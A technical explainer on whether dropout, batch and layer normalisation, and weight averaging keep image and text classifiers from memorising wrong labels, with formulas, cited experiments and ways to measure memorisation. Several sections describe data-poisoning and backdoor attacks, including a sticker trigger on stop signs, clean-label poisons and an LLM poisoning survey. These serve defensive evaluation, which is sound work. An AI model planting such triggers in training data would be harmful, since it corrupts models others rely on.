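# Dropout, normalisation and weight averaging as defences against corrupted training data

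## What the three techniques do and how training data goes wrong

Dropout, normalisation and weight averaging are standard parts of neural-network training. Engineers adopted dropout to curb overfitting, normalisation mainly to make training faster and steadier, and weight averaging to smooth out noise from the training procedure. People now also use all three as defences against bad data, because almost any large training set contains some wrong examples and the techniques seem to discourage a network from fitting single examples too closely.

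### Learning, overfitting and memorisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. A classifier outputs one probability for each class.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the recorded labels. The loss is calculated the same way whether those labels are right or wrong. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves all the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate controls the size of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an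 epoch, and a run usually lasts many epochs.

A large network can find very complicated relationships in its data. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, point out that when data is limited, many of these relationships come from sampling noise, so they hold in the training set but not in new data, even from the same source. Learning them is called overfitting, and regularisation is anything in training that discourages the model from doing so. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Early stopping tracks performance on a validation set held back from training and ends the run as soon as that performance starts to get worse.

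Memorisation, a narrower idea, occurs when a network gives an example's recorded label only because that example was in the training set. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the usual definition to Vitaly Feldman, who measures memorisation as the probability that the trained model gives the recorded label, minus the same probability when the example is left out of training. For a cat labelled "truck", the difference can come close to one, because no other picture would lead the network to call that cat a truck. Memorisation isn't always harmful. The survey cites work in which memorising rare, atypical examples improved accuracy on similar rare cases, a benefit that would be lost if a technique suppressed all memorisation.

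### Six kinds of corruption

| Kind | Example | Pattern of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric label noise | A frog carries a label drawn at random from the other classes | Scattered |
| Human label noise | An annotator calls a blurry truck an automobile | Partly consistent |
| Damaged inputs | A file error turns a correctly labelled photograph into static | Usually scattered |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | A saboteur mislabels part of a public dataset to make models trained on it worse at everything | Either |
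| Targeted poisoning | A fraudster plants examples so that one particular email passes a spam filter | Consistent, around one input |
| Backdoor | An attacker adds stop signs that bear a small sticker and the label "speed limit" | Consistent |

Symmetric noise is the laboratory version of a labelling mistake. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, give the definition: with K classes and a noise rate ρ, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − ρ, and each wrong class gets ρ/(K − 1). At 40% noise with ten classes, 60% of the frogs still say "frog" and about 4.4% say "ship". The true label remains the most common one until ρ passes 90%. (Some experimenters draw the replacement from all the classes, the true one included, so their "40%" means 36% wrong labels when there are ten classes.)

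Human annotators make a different kind of mistake. Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, with three workers to each image. All three agreed on 60.27% of the images. Single annotators were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote cut that to 9.03%. A deliberately bad version of the labels, which uses a wrong label wherever any worker gave one, has an error rate of 40.21%. The errors are concentrated in certain pairs of classes. Annotators confused trucks and automobiles around 25–30% of the time, while errors between most other pairs look like symmetric noise at a low rate. In CIFAR-100N, the hundred-class version, the most common annotation for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was a wrong class, so a model that learned the prevailing pattern for streetcars and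 ignored the exceptions would learn the wrong label.

Damage to inputs is scattered when it affects each image independently, but it can also correlate with the label. If one hospital's scanner leaves a smear on every image and that hospital contributes mostly images of sick patients, the smear predicts the label, and the network can use it like any other predictive feature.

An attacker can produce such a clue on purpose. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. Indiscriminate attacks raise the overall error on clean test data, targeted attacks cause errors on specific clean inputs, and backdoor attacks plant a trigger together with a label of the attacker's choice, which typically teaches the model a strong correlation between the two. An indiscriminate attacker can flip labels at random, which produces symmetric noise, or optimise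 the planted examples against a model of the victim's training, which can produce far more coordinated corruption. The survey also lists cases outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from its users, and a group of extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

An attack does not need wrong labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes "clean label" poisons, in which every altered example carries a label that a human would accept. It also separates data poisoning, where the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over the result, so only a victim of data poisoning can choose the dropout rate. In either case, a competent backdoor barely changes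 performance on ordinary inputs, so an ordinary accuracy test is a poor way to find it.

### The techniques by their formulas

**Dropout.** Srivastava and colleagues switch off randomly chosen units at each training step. If yⱼ is the output of unit j and q the keep probability, the next layer receives

ỹⱼ = rⱼ · yⱼ, where rⱼ = 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

Dropout draws new r's each time an example is presented, so a network with n units becomes 2ⁿ possible "thinned" networks that share their weights. After training, all the units stay on and their outgoing weights are multiplied by q, which keeps the expected input to the next layer the same as in training. Most current libraries instead divide the surviving outputs by q during training. The notation is easy to misread because the 2014 paper writes p for the chance of keeping a unit, while many libraries use p for the chance of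 dropping it.

**Batch normalisation (BN).** Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted faster training, and matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in a fourteenth of the steps. For one activation, with values x₁ … xₘ over a batch of m examples, BN computes

μ = (1/m) Σ xᵢ and σ² = (1/m) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²,

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. SGD trains γ and β along with the weights, so the network can undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss. During training, μ and σ² are computed from the batch, so the output for one example depends on the other examples in its batch, including corrupted ones. In use, a prediction should depend only on its own input, so the network switches to stored averages of μ and σ² from the training data. Any corrupted inputs in that data affect those averages too.

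**Layer normalisation (LN).** Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, turned the calculation on its side to suit recurrent networks, which process sequences of varying length. For a single example whose layer has H units with summed inputs a₁ … a_H, LN computes

μ = (1/H) Σ aᵢ, σ² = (1/H) Σ (aᵢ − μ)² and âᵢ = (aᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε).

LN then applies a learned scale and shift, as BN does. The 2016 formula omits the ε, but *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the version with it. LN computes each example's statistics from that example alone, and the computation is the same in training and in use. Ba and colleagues also show that multiplying a single input by a constant leaves the normalised result unchanged. With BN, this holds only when the whole dataset is rescaled together. So in a layer that acts directly on the pixels, LN cancels the dimming of a single photograph,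 while BN doesn't.

**Weight averaging.** The idea is older than deep learning. David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990, then Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, studied noisy step-by-step optimisation and proposed reporting the average of the points visited in place of the last one. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, brought a plain average to deep networks as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They train a network for all or, say, three quarters of its usual run, continue with a learning rate that is constant or repeatedly jumps back up, and collect weights w at the end of each epoch or cycle. If n sets are already in the average w̄, the next one enters as

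w̄ ← (n · w̄ + w) / (n + 1).

A network with BN then needs one more pass over the training data to update its stored statistics, because they were computed with the old weights and not with w̄.

The exponential moving average (EMA) forgets gradually. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, write it as

w̄ₜ₊₁ = α · w̄ₜ + (1 − α) · wₜ₊₁,

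with a decay α usually between 0.9 and 0.9999. At 0.9, weights from ten updates back count about a third as much as the newest. At 0.9999 it takes ten thousand updates to fade that far. In these forms neither average feeds back into training: SGD follows the path it would have followed anyway. A prediction ensemble is a different thing, since it keeps several models and averages their outputs, at several times the cost per prediction. The usual reason to average weights today is efficiency. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tested it on seven kinds of model, from speech recognition to translation, and estimated a 15% saving in computing time.

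### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether ordinary regularisation keeps a network from memorising much. They replaced every label in a dataset with a random one, kept those labels fixed for the whole run, and trained standard image networks without retuning anything.

On CIFAR-10, with explicit regularisers off, every architecture tested reached at least 99.3% accuracy on the random training labels. Accuracy on test images stayed near 10%, which is chance. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with or without batch normalisation. The optimisation was not hard either, since random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor.

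Random labels are harder to memorise on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in a thousand classes. With all the regularisers off, the larger Inception V3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Weight decay alone reduced that to 87.81%, and weight decay with dropout gave 91.18%. Memorisation was therefore slightly higher with dropout added, but the figures have no error bars, and a three-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Even with two standard regularisers on, the network still fitted more than nine in ten of the random labels.

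AlexNet, an older design, was the one exception. With weight decay on, it fitted the true labels of CIFAR-10 perfectly but failed to converge on the random ones. A defence needs this selectivity, but it appeared in only one architecture, and the experimenters did not vary the strength of the regularisers to see whether others could be made to behave the same way.

The networks also fitted corrupted inputs. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of each image separately, or replaced the images with random noise, training error still fell to zero, and the networks began to fit the data sooner than they had with real photographs and random labels. They guess that noise images differ from one another more than two photographs of dogs do, which makes each one easier to match to an arbitrary label. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly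 at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards chance as corruption increased. A network therefore learns whatever real signal remains and memorises the rest.

The result has held up, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still builds on its conclusion that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It is more limited as evidence about defences, because a network trained on entirely random labels has no real pattern to learn and can lower the loss only by memorising. When only some of the labels in a real dataset are wrong, the network can first lower the loss more easily by learning the real patterns in the data.

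### Right labels first, wrong labels later

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. In the first phase the network predicted the true class even for many images whose recorded label was wrong. Later it went back on those answers and reproduced the wrong labels. The first phase is early learning, and the explanation lies in the gradient of the usual classification loss, the cross-entropy:

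∇L = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the list of probabilities that the network gives for example i, and yᵢ is the recorded label written as a list with a 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. Jᵢ describes how the network's output for that example changes with each weight. The label enters the sum only through pᵢ − yᵢ, which scales how much the example contributes. This difference is large when the prediction and label disagree and close to zero when they match.

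In a simplified example with ten classes, the network at first treats all frogs alike and gives every class a probability of 0.1. A frog labelled "frog" has a term of 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 in the frog entry, which pushes the frog probability up. A frog labelled "ship" has a term of +0.1 there, which pushes it down weakly. If 60% of the frogs are labelled correctly, the frog entry averages 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, which pushes the frog probability up strongly. The ship entry, with 4.4% of the labels, averages +0.056, which pushes the ship probability down slightly. The effects of the wrong labels largely cancel out because the labels are spread over nine classes.

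When the frog probability rises to 0.6, each correctly labelled example has a term of −0.4 and each mislabelled one has a term of +0.6. There are three correctly labelled frogs for every two mislabelled ones, so the terms cancel exactly. The features that frogs share can then lower the loss no further, and the model can reduce it only by memorising what distinguishes individual images. As the correctly labelled images approach a perfect fit, their terms fade towards zero and the mislabelled images dominate the gradient.

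Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a linear classifier separating two clouds of points with randomly corrupted labels. At first, gradient descent moves towards the correct boundary and accuracy on the mislabelled points improves. This period lasts longer when the learning rate is smaller. During it, the gradient terms of the correctly labelled examples shrink while those of the mislabelled ones grow. Given unlimited time, the classifier memorises every wrong label. The theorem assumes nearly as many dimensions as data points, and Liu and colleagues leave its extension to deep networks as an open problem. The two cases are linked by the shared form of their gradients and by the ResNet-34 run, which behaves as the theory would suggest.

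Early stopping is useful here because weights saved near the point where validation accuracy starts to fall have learned the shared patterns and few of the wrong labels. It can help even without added noise. In one ImageNet run by Zhang and colleagues with the original labels, test accuracy peaked at 72.57% and ended at 67.18%, though they found no benefit on CIFAR-10. If the validation labels contain the same consistent mistakes as the training labels, stopping at the best validation score will favour a model that has learned those mistakes.

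The arithmetic also suggests that consistent errors will cause trouble. If 30% of the trucks are labelled "automobile", the average term for "automobile" starts at 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so early learning pulls trucks part of the way towards the wrong class. Where most annotators chose the wrong class, as with the streetcars in CIFAR-100N, early learning pulls hardest towards that class. A backdoor is more extreme because the sticker appears only on stop signs labelled "speed limit". Fifty such images among fifty thousand pull weakly in total, but they all pull in the same direction, so by this argument the network should learn the sticker much as it learns any other feature that predicts a label.

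## Measuring whether a model has learned the bad examples

Test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a technique has kept a network from learning wrong labels, because a network can memorise a few hundred mislabelled photographs and still classify new ones almost as well as if it hadn't. The direct method is to corrupt some training examples on purpose, record which ones, and check what the trained network predicts for them.

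### A test with known errors

1. Start from data whose labels someone has checked, and set aside a clean test set.
2. Give a random subset false labels, and record the true and the false label of each example. The errors should resemble the ones the trainer is worried about.
3. Train the network without the technique.
4. Train it again with the technique, on the same corrupted copy of the data.
5. Run both networks on the corrupted subset as they would run in use, with dropout off and BN on its stored statistics. Compare each prediction with both labels.

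*Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers* (Singhal and Kim, 2025) defines three scores for the last step. The memorisation score is the percentage of corrupted examples for which the model predicts the false label, the recovery score is the percentage for which it predicts the true label, and the random-prediction score is the percentage for which it predicts any other label.

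Suppose 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carry false labels. Without the technique, the network predicts the false label for 450 of them and the true label for 40, so it scores 90% for memorisation, 8% for recovery and 2% for random predictions. With the technique, the scores are 40%, 20% and 40%. Memorisation falls by 50 points, but recovery rises by only 12, while random predictions rise by 38. The rise in random predictions, which the memorisation score alone would not show, suggests that the technique damaged learning in general.

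Singhal and Kim use 1% false labels in their experiments on layer normalisation. At that rate, overall training accuracy is almost useless for measuring memorisation, because a network that memorises every false label can beat one that memorises none by only one percentage point. Scores on the corrupted examples alone are also imprecise when there are few of them. With 500 corrupted examples, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and with 50 examples it is about 7.

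A network can score above zero for memorisation without having memorised any false labels. Under symmetric noise with K classes, a network that is unaffected by the false labels and is right with probability a will still predict the false label by accident with probability (1 − a)/(K − 1), which is 2.2% for ten classes and 80% accuracy. With human errors the accidental rate can be much higher, since networks and annotators tend to confuse the same classes. It helps to hold back some of the corrupted examples from training and score those as well. A network that reproduces 60% of the false labels it trained on and 5% of those it never saw has mostly memorised, whereas one with figures of 60% and 55% has learned a pattern in the errors.

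### Unprotected networks already resist a lot of random noise

The run without the technique matters because it may do surprisingly well. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added α randomly labelled examples for every clean one in several image datasets and used no special defence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a small convolutional network still reached 91% test accuracy at α = 100, where 89% of all labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% at α = 10, where 82% are wrong. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network's top five guesses included the true class 70% of the time at α = 5.

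Rolnick and colleagues kept the number of clean examples fixed, so α = 10 means a training set eleven times as large, not one in which errors have replaced most of the good labels. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed more clean examples as the noise increased, from about 2,000 at α = 10 to 10,000 at α = 50. The extra examples were mostly repeats of the same images under new random labels, which might have made the noise easier to overcome, but a check on MNIST with fresh images gave essentially the same result.

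By contrast, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, replaced good labels with errors by flipping 60% of the labels in CIFAR-10 itself. An ordinary network ended training at 59% test accuracy. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, but a large part of the gap in accuracy probably comes from the difference in how many clean examples the networks were trained on.

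Chen and colleagues also explain why more data helps. In a toy problem with eight possible inputs, two classes and a 25% error rate, a classifier trained on eight examples can fit every label, including the errors, and is then right 75% of the time. With 32 examples, the same input appears with conflicting labels, so the best possible fit is the majority label at each input, which is the true one. Training accuracy drops to 75%, but true accuracy rises to 100%. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that, as data grows without limit, certain networks reach the best achievable accuracy under any symmetric noise rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. Real datasets are finite, so the theorem can't replace the control run.

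Rolnick and colleagues found similar robustness to uneven noise, as long as the true label was still the most common by at least a small margin. They excluded errors chosen by an adversary.

### Slower learning can look like protection

These comparisons can mislead mainly because of early learning. Anything that slows training will lower the memorisation score at a given epoch, whether or not it treats good and bad labels differently.

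Comparing networks only at the end of training can make dropout look more effective than it is. Suppose that after 100 epochs the plain network fits 99% of the correct labels and 95% of the false ones, while the network with dropout fits 88% and 12%. If the plain network also fitted 88% and 12% after epoch 20, dropout has only slowed the learning, and stopping the plain run at epoch 20 would have given the same result in a fifth of the computing time.

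To find out, save the weights of both runs at regular intervals and compare them in three ways.

Checkpoints trained with and without the technique can be compared at equal clean accuracy, meaning that both fit the same share of the correctly labelled training examples. If the checkpoint trained with the technique has memorised fewer of the mislabelled examples, the technique is selective. Test accuracy is less convenient for pairing checkpoints because it often rises and then falls under label noise, so a run can reach the same value twice.

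Checkpoints paired at equal training loss fit the whole training set equally well, but they can differ in how well they fit the correct labels and how well they fit the false ones. Both losses must be measured with dropout turned off, as it is when the network is used, because switching units off itself raises the loss.

The practical comparison gives both runs the same compute budget and tunes the learning rate separately for each. Rolnick and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls as label noise rises, so a rate chosen on clean data can put either run at a disadvantage. A technique may do better at equal compute only because it slows learning. That is still useful to someone who can't tell when to stop training, but it isn't evidence that the technique selectively resists the bad examples.

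All three comparisons need several seeds, that is, repeated runs with different random starting weights and batch orders. Three seeds are common but can be too few. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary network trained on tissue images averaged 76.3% over three seeds at one setting, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With that much variation, a three-point advantage in a single pair of runs would not be good evidence of a real difference. Using the same seeds and the same corrupted examples in both arms of a comparison removes some of this variation.

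### Scores for data without known errors

Sometimes nobody knows which labels are wrong, and the trainer wants to measure memorisation in the actual run. Three scores are available.

**Leave-one-out.** Feldman's definition of memorisation scores each training example by the difference in the model's prediction on it when trained with and without that example. The same difference measured on another input gives the example's influence on that input. Neither calculation uses true labels, but the exact version needs separate training runs for every example. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut, in which each run leaves out a random 30% of the data and the score compares the runs that included an example with those that didn't. This still takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

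The score also misses errors that come in groups. Becker and colleagues point out that two near-identical examples can both be memorised and still score low, because removing one leaves the other in place. A backdoor should be an extreme case. If fifty stop signs carry the sticker, removing one changes almost nothing, so the trainer would have to remove the whole suspected group to see an effect.

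**Random-label heads.** Becker and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They give every training example a second, random label and train an extra output layer (a head) to predict it from the network's internal features. The head's errors don't change the rest of the network. If the head succeeds, the features must identify individual examples. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, a head on an image transformer reached about 70% accuracy by the end of training, while a head on the untrained network failed.

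Dropout and weight decay both lowered this accuracy. In runs with 10% false labels, the accuracy also tracked how many of those labels the network fitted, which is good evidence that the measure works for a whole network. For single images, it barely correlates with the leave-one-out score (0.08). The two measure different things, since a network can store the details of a photograph that it would have classified correctly without training on it.

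Low random-label accuracy at one head doesn't prove that the network hasn't learned the bad examples. When Becker and colleagues penalised the network for letting the last layer's head predict random labels, accuracy on those labels fell at that layer but rose in layers 2 to 6. Lower random-label accuracy also doesn't always mean a better model, since the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but reduced it on CIFAR-100.

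**Susceptibility.** In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) start from the observation that good networks are slow to learn a wrong label. They repeatedly trained two networks on a picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network first trained on clean data took 99 steps to learn the label, while the one first trained with 50% label noise took two.

Their score turns this into a routine check. Take one batch of inputs and give it random labels. At regular points in the run, measure the loss Φ̃ on that batch, take a single training step on a copy of the network, measure the loss again and throw the copy away. If W(τ) are the weights at check τ and W̃(τ+1) the weights of the copy after its step, the susceptibility after t checks is the average drop in loss:

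ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ [Φ̃(W(τ)) − Φ̃(W̃(τ+1))], summed over τ = 1 … t.

A low ζ means the network resists fitting random labels. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, ζ correlated at 0.88 with the share of false labels memorised. But a network that gives the same answer to everything also memorises little, so Forouzesh and colleagues also require high training accuracy. Among networks with equally low ζ, those with above-average training accuracy averaged 76% on clean test data, while those with poor training accuracy averaged 52%.

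A smaller learning rate makes the test step smaller, which can lower ζ by itself, so two runs with different rates aren't directly comparable. Susceptibility also concerns arbitrary labels, so a network could resist those well and still have learned that a sticker means "speed limit".

### When a noisy validation set still ranks models

Many trainers have no clean labels at all, and have to choose between models using a validation set with the same errors as the training set. For symmetric noise this works. Let a be a model's true accuracy and ε the flip rate. A prediction matches the recorded label if the model is right and the label was left alone, or if the model is wrong and the label happened to flip to the same wrong class. If the model's errors are independent of the flips, the measured accuracy is

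a(1 − ε) + (1 − a) · ε/(K − 1).

With ten classes (K = 10) and a noise rate of ε = 0.2, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 72.2% and 64.4% on noisy labels. These scores are too low, but they rank the models correctly as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K. The gap between the scores shrinks by the factor 1 − εK/(K − 1). At ε = 0.8, the same ten-point difference becomes 1.1 points, which is too small to detect with a small validation set. By the bound of Chen and colleagues, a score measured on 1,000 noisy examples overstates a given model's accuracy on noisy labels by at most 4.8 points, with 99% confidence.

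Chen and colleagues also prove that, under uneven noise, a perfect classifier gets the highest possible noisy accuracy if the chance of each flip depends only on the true class and the true label remains the most common one in every class. A perfect classifier will therefore rank first if it is among the candidates, but the others may be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose that in a balanced ten-class set 40% of trucks carry the label "automobile" and all other labels are correct. Model A calls 30% of trucks automobiles and makes no other mistakes, so its true accuracy is 97%. Model B gets 10% of frogs wrong and nothing else, so its true accuracy is 99%. On the noisy labels A scores 95.4% and B scores 95.0%, because A's mistakes about trucks lower its score only slightly when the labels are often wrong in the same way.

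Noisy validation has worked well for choosing a checkpoint within one run. Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and held out 5,000 noisy examples for validation. The final weights scored 74% on clean test data, while the checkpoint with the best noisy validation score reached 90%. The method also worked on Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, where noisy and clean validation led to test accuracies of 69.1% and 69.0%. Ma and colleagues got similar results on their tissue images at 50% symmetric noise, where the chosen checkpoint scored 93.0%, compared with 93.8% for the best checkpoint and 52.3% at the end of training. At 90% noise, which is above the (K − 1)/K limit of 88.9% for nine classes, the chosen checkpoint was no better than guessing.

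Comparing different networks takes more data. Forouzesh and colleagues found that accuracy on a small noisy validation set correlated poorly with true accuracy, and that the set had to be about ten times larger to work as well as their susceptibility score.

### Why human and planted errors are harder

The formula assumes that a model's mistakes coincide with the label errors only by chance. Human errors break this assumption because a model can learn them. For *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected about 500,000 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro, 15% of them listed in the wrong category by sellers. They trained text classifiers on the listed categories and tested them on wrongly listed products that the models had never seen. The models repeated up to 70% of the sellers' mistakes. With symmetric noise at the same 15% rate, the models repeated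 almost none of the errors.

On a noisy validation set, a model can score higher by repeating sellers' mistakes. For example, suppose 15% of products are wrongly listed and two models are both right on 80% of the correctly listed ones. On the wrongly listed products, model X repeats the seller's mistake 70% of the time and finds the true category 10% of the time, while model Y repeats the mistake 10% of the time and finds the true category 70% of the time. Against the recorded labels, X scores 78.5% and Y scores 69.5%. Against the true labels, X scores 69.5% and Y scores 78.5%.

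The sellers' real errors also did more harm than symmetric noise. An ordinary model reached 74.9% accuracy after training on clean labels, 72.0% with symmetric noise and 63.7% with the sellers' errors. None of the nine noise-handling methods that Rączkowska and colleagues tried noticeably improved on 63.7%. The researchers trained without dropout or weight decay, so the experiment doesn't test either.

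Human errors change the timing too. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) studied models that find the names of people, places and organisations in news text in *NOISEBENCH*. They took one set of 5,885 sentences with labels from six error-prone sources. For each source, they also simulated labels that confused each pair of classes as often as the source did. The test score is F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of findings that are correct.

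| Source of the labels | Noise, real / simulated | F1 with real errors | F1 with simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% / 5.9% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, best label chosen | 15.3% / 17.9% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% / 41.3% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against databases | 31.3% / 39.2% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Hand-written rules and older models | 40.4% / 41.2% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
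| A language model (GPT-3.5) | 45.6% / 47.2% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

Real errors did more harm than simulated ones in five cases out of six, even though the simulated sets contained slightly more noise. Merdjanovska and colleagues also trained models for 100 epochs and, after each epoch, scored their predictions on the training sentences against both the noisy and the clean labels. Models trained on simulated errors at first agreed better with the clean labels, as expected from early learning, and memorised the errors later. Those trained on real errors agreed better with the noisy labels from the start. A smaller model and one with random starting weights behaved the same way.

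Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorisation. Some of it may be pattern-learning like that seen at Allegro, since an annotator who labels one "Swiss" as a place will probably do so again. Either way, there is no early phase free of the errors that a defence could preserve. Even stopping at the ideal epoch, chosen with the clean test labels, raised the average F1 only from 77.2 to 77.8. A defence that works by delaying memorisation can therefore pass a test with randomly flipped labels and fail on real data. The known errors in step 2 should therefore include real ones, such as the incorrect human labels in CIFAR-10N.

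For human errors, checked labels can show whether a model has learned the mistakes, and a thousand of them will measure an 80% accuracy to within about 2.5 points. The same labels could instead be used for training. When Merdjanovska and colleagues trained their models further on a small clean set, the average F1 rose to 82.7, far more than stopping training at the ideal point achieved.

Even a checked validation set can fail to reveal planted errors. If the set comes from the same source as the training data and keeps the attacker's labels, a model that has learned the backdoor scores slightly higher than one that hasn't. If someone corrects the labels, a trigger on one image in a thousand can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the set contains no triggers, the two models may score the same. Measuring a backdoor requires inputs that carry the trigger, with their true labels.

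## Setting dropout when some labels are wrong

Dropout randomly turns units off at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. Whether this prevents the network from memorising wrong labels depends on how it would have to store them. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra show whether it does.

### The penalty in a linear model

Take a model that predicts a number y as a weighted sum Σ wⱼxⱼ of its input features, and apply dropout to the features. With the scaling that current libraries use, each xⱼ becomes rⱼxⱼ/q, where rⱼ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The factor rⱼ/q has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − q)/q. The expected squared error of a noisy prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance, so

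E[(y − Σ wⱼrⱼxⱼ/q)²] = (y − Σ wⱼxⱼ)² + ((1 − q)/q) · Σ wⱼ²xⱼ².

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the dropout penalty, which grows as q falls and as the model puts more weight on active features.

Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "truck". The features that cats share already give the right answer, which leaves a gap of 1 between the model's output and the recorded label, and only features peculiar to this picture can close it. At q = 0.5, the factor (1 − q)/q is 1. With one peculiar feature of value 1, training minimises (1 − w)² + w², so the best weight is ½ and the model closes 50% of the gap. With ten such features, training minimises (1 − 10w)² + 10w², so the best weight for each is 1/11 and together they close 10/11 of the gap, or 91%. Ten features do better because the effects of randomly dropping them partly average out.

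With k features the model closes k/(k + (1 − q)/q) of the gap:

| Features that carry the pattern | q = 0.9 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | 99% | 91% | 71% | 53% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 92% |

If the model answers "truck" whenever its output exceeds ½, it reproduces the false label unless q is below 1/(k + 1). That limit is 0.5 for one peculiar feature (k = 1) and 0.09 for ten. A q of 0.09 is severe, though a pattern carried by a hundred features would still reach 91% at that setting.

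Dropout favours patterns that many features encode redundantly. This often helps, since ears, snout and fur all point to "dog", while a single odd patch of background may be all that distinguishes one mislabelled photograph. But the formula doesn't account for whether a pattern is true. Dropout also favours a scanner smear that covers hundreds of pixels, or the general blurriness that leads annotators to call a truck an automobile, because many features encode these too.

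With dropout, the best weight for a feature doesn't depend on how many images share it. If the feature appears in m images with the same gap to close, both terms of the loss grow m-fold and the best weight stays the same. Weight decay adds one fixed penalty c·w² for the whole dataset, so the best weight for a single feature is m/(m + c). With c = 10, the model closes 9% of the gap for a feature found in one image and 99% for a feature found in a thousand. Weight decay therefore resists fitting features found in only one image in a way that dropout by itself doesn't. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes dropout for linear regression as weight decay applied after rescaling every feature to the same overall size, which removes the disadvantage that a rare feature would otherwise have.

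### From squared error to classifiers

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and this changes the picture for the worse. Wager and colleagues analyse generalised linear models, a family that includes linear regression and logistic regression (a one-layer classifier for two classes). For logistic regression they get an approximate penalty of

½ · ((1 − q)/q) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²,

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the classes for example i. The labels don't appear in it at all, so dropout has no direct way to treat a wrong label differently from a right one. The new factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A large weight therefore costs little if the feature is usually absent and the model is confident whenever it is present.

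Wager and colleagues count this as a strength, because rare words are often the most informative ones in a document. They simulated data in which all the signal came from 50 rare features, each active 4% of the time, and another 1,000 features were always active but uninformative. On test examples that contained some signal, dropout reached 73% accuracy, compared with 66% for tuned weight decay. The same property is a worry for someone with suspect data, because a trigger is also a rare feature that makes a confident prediction possible.

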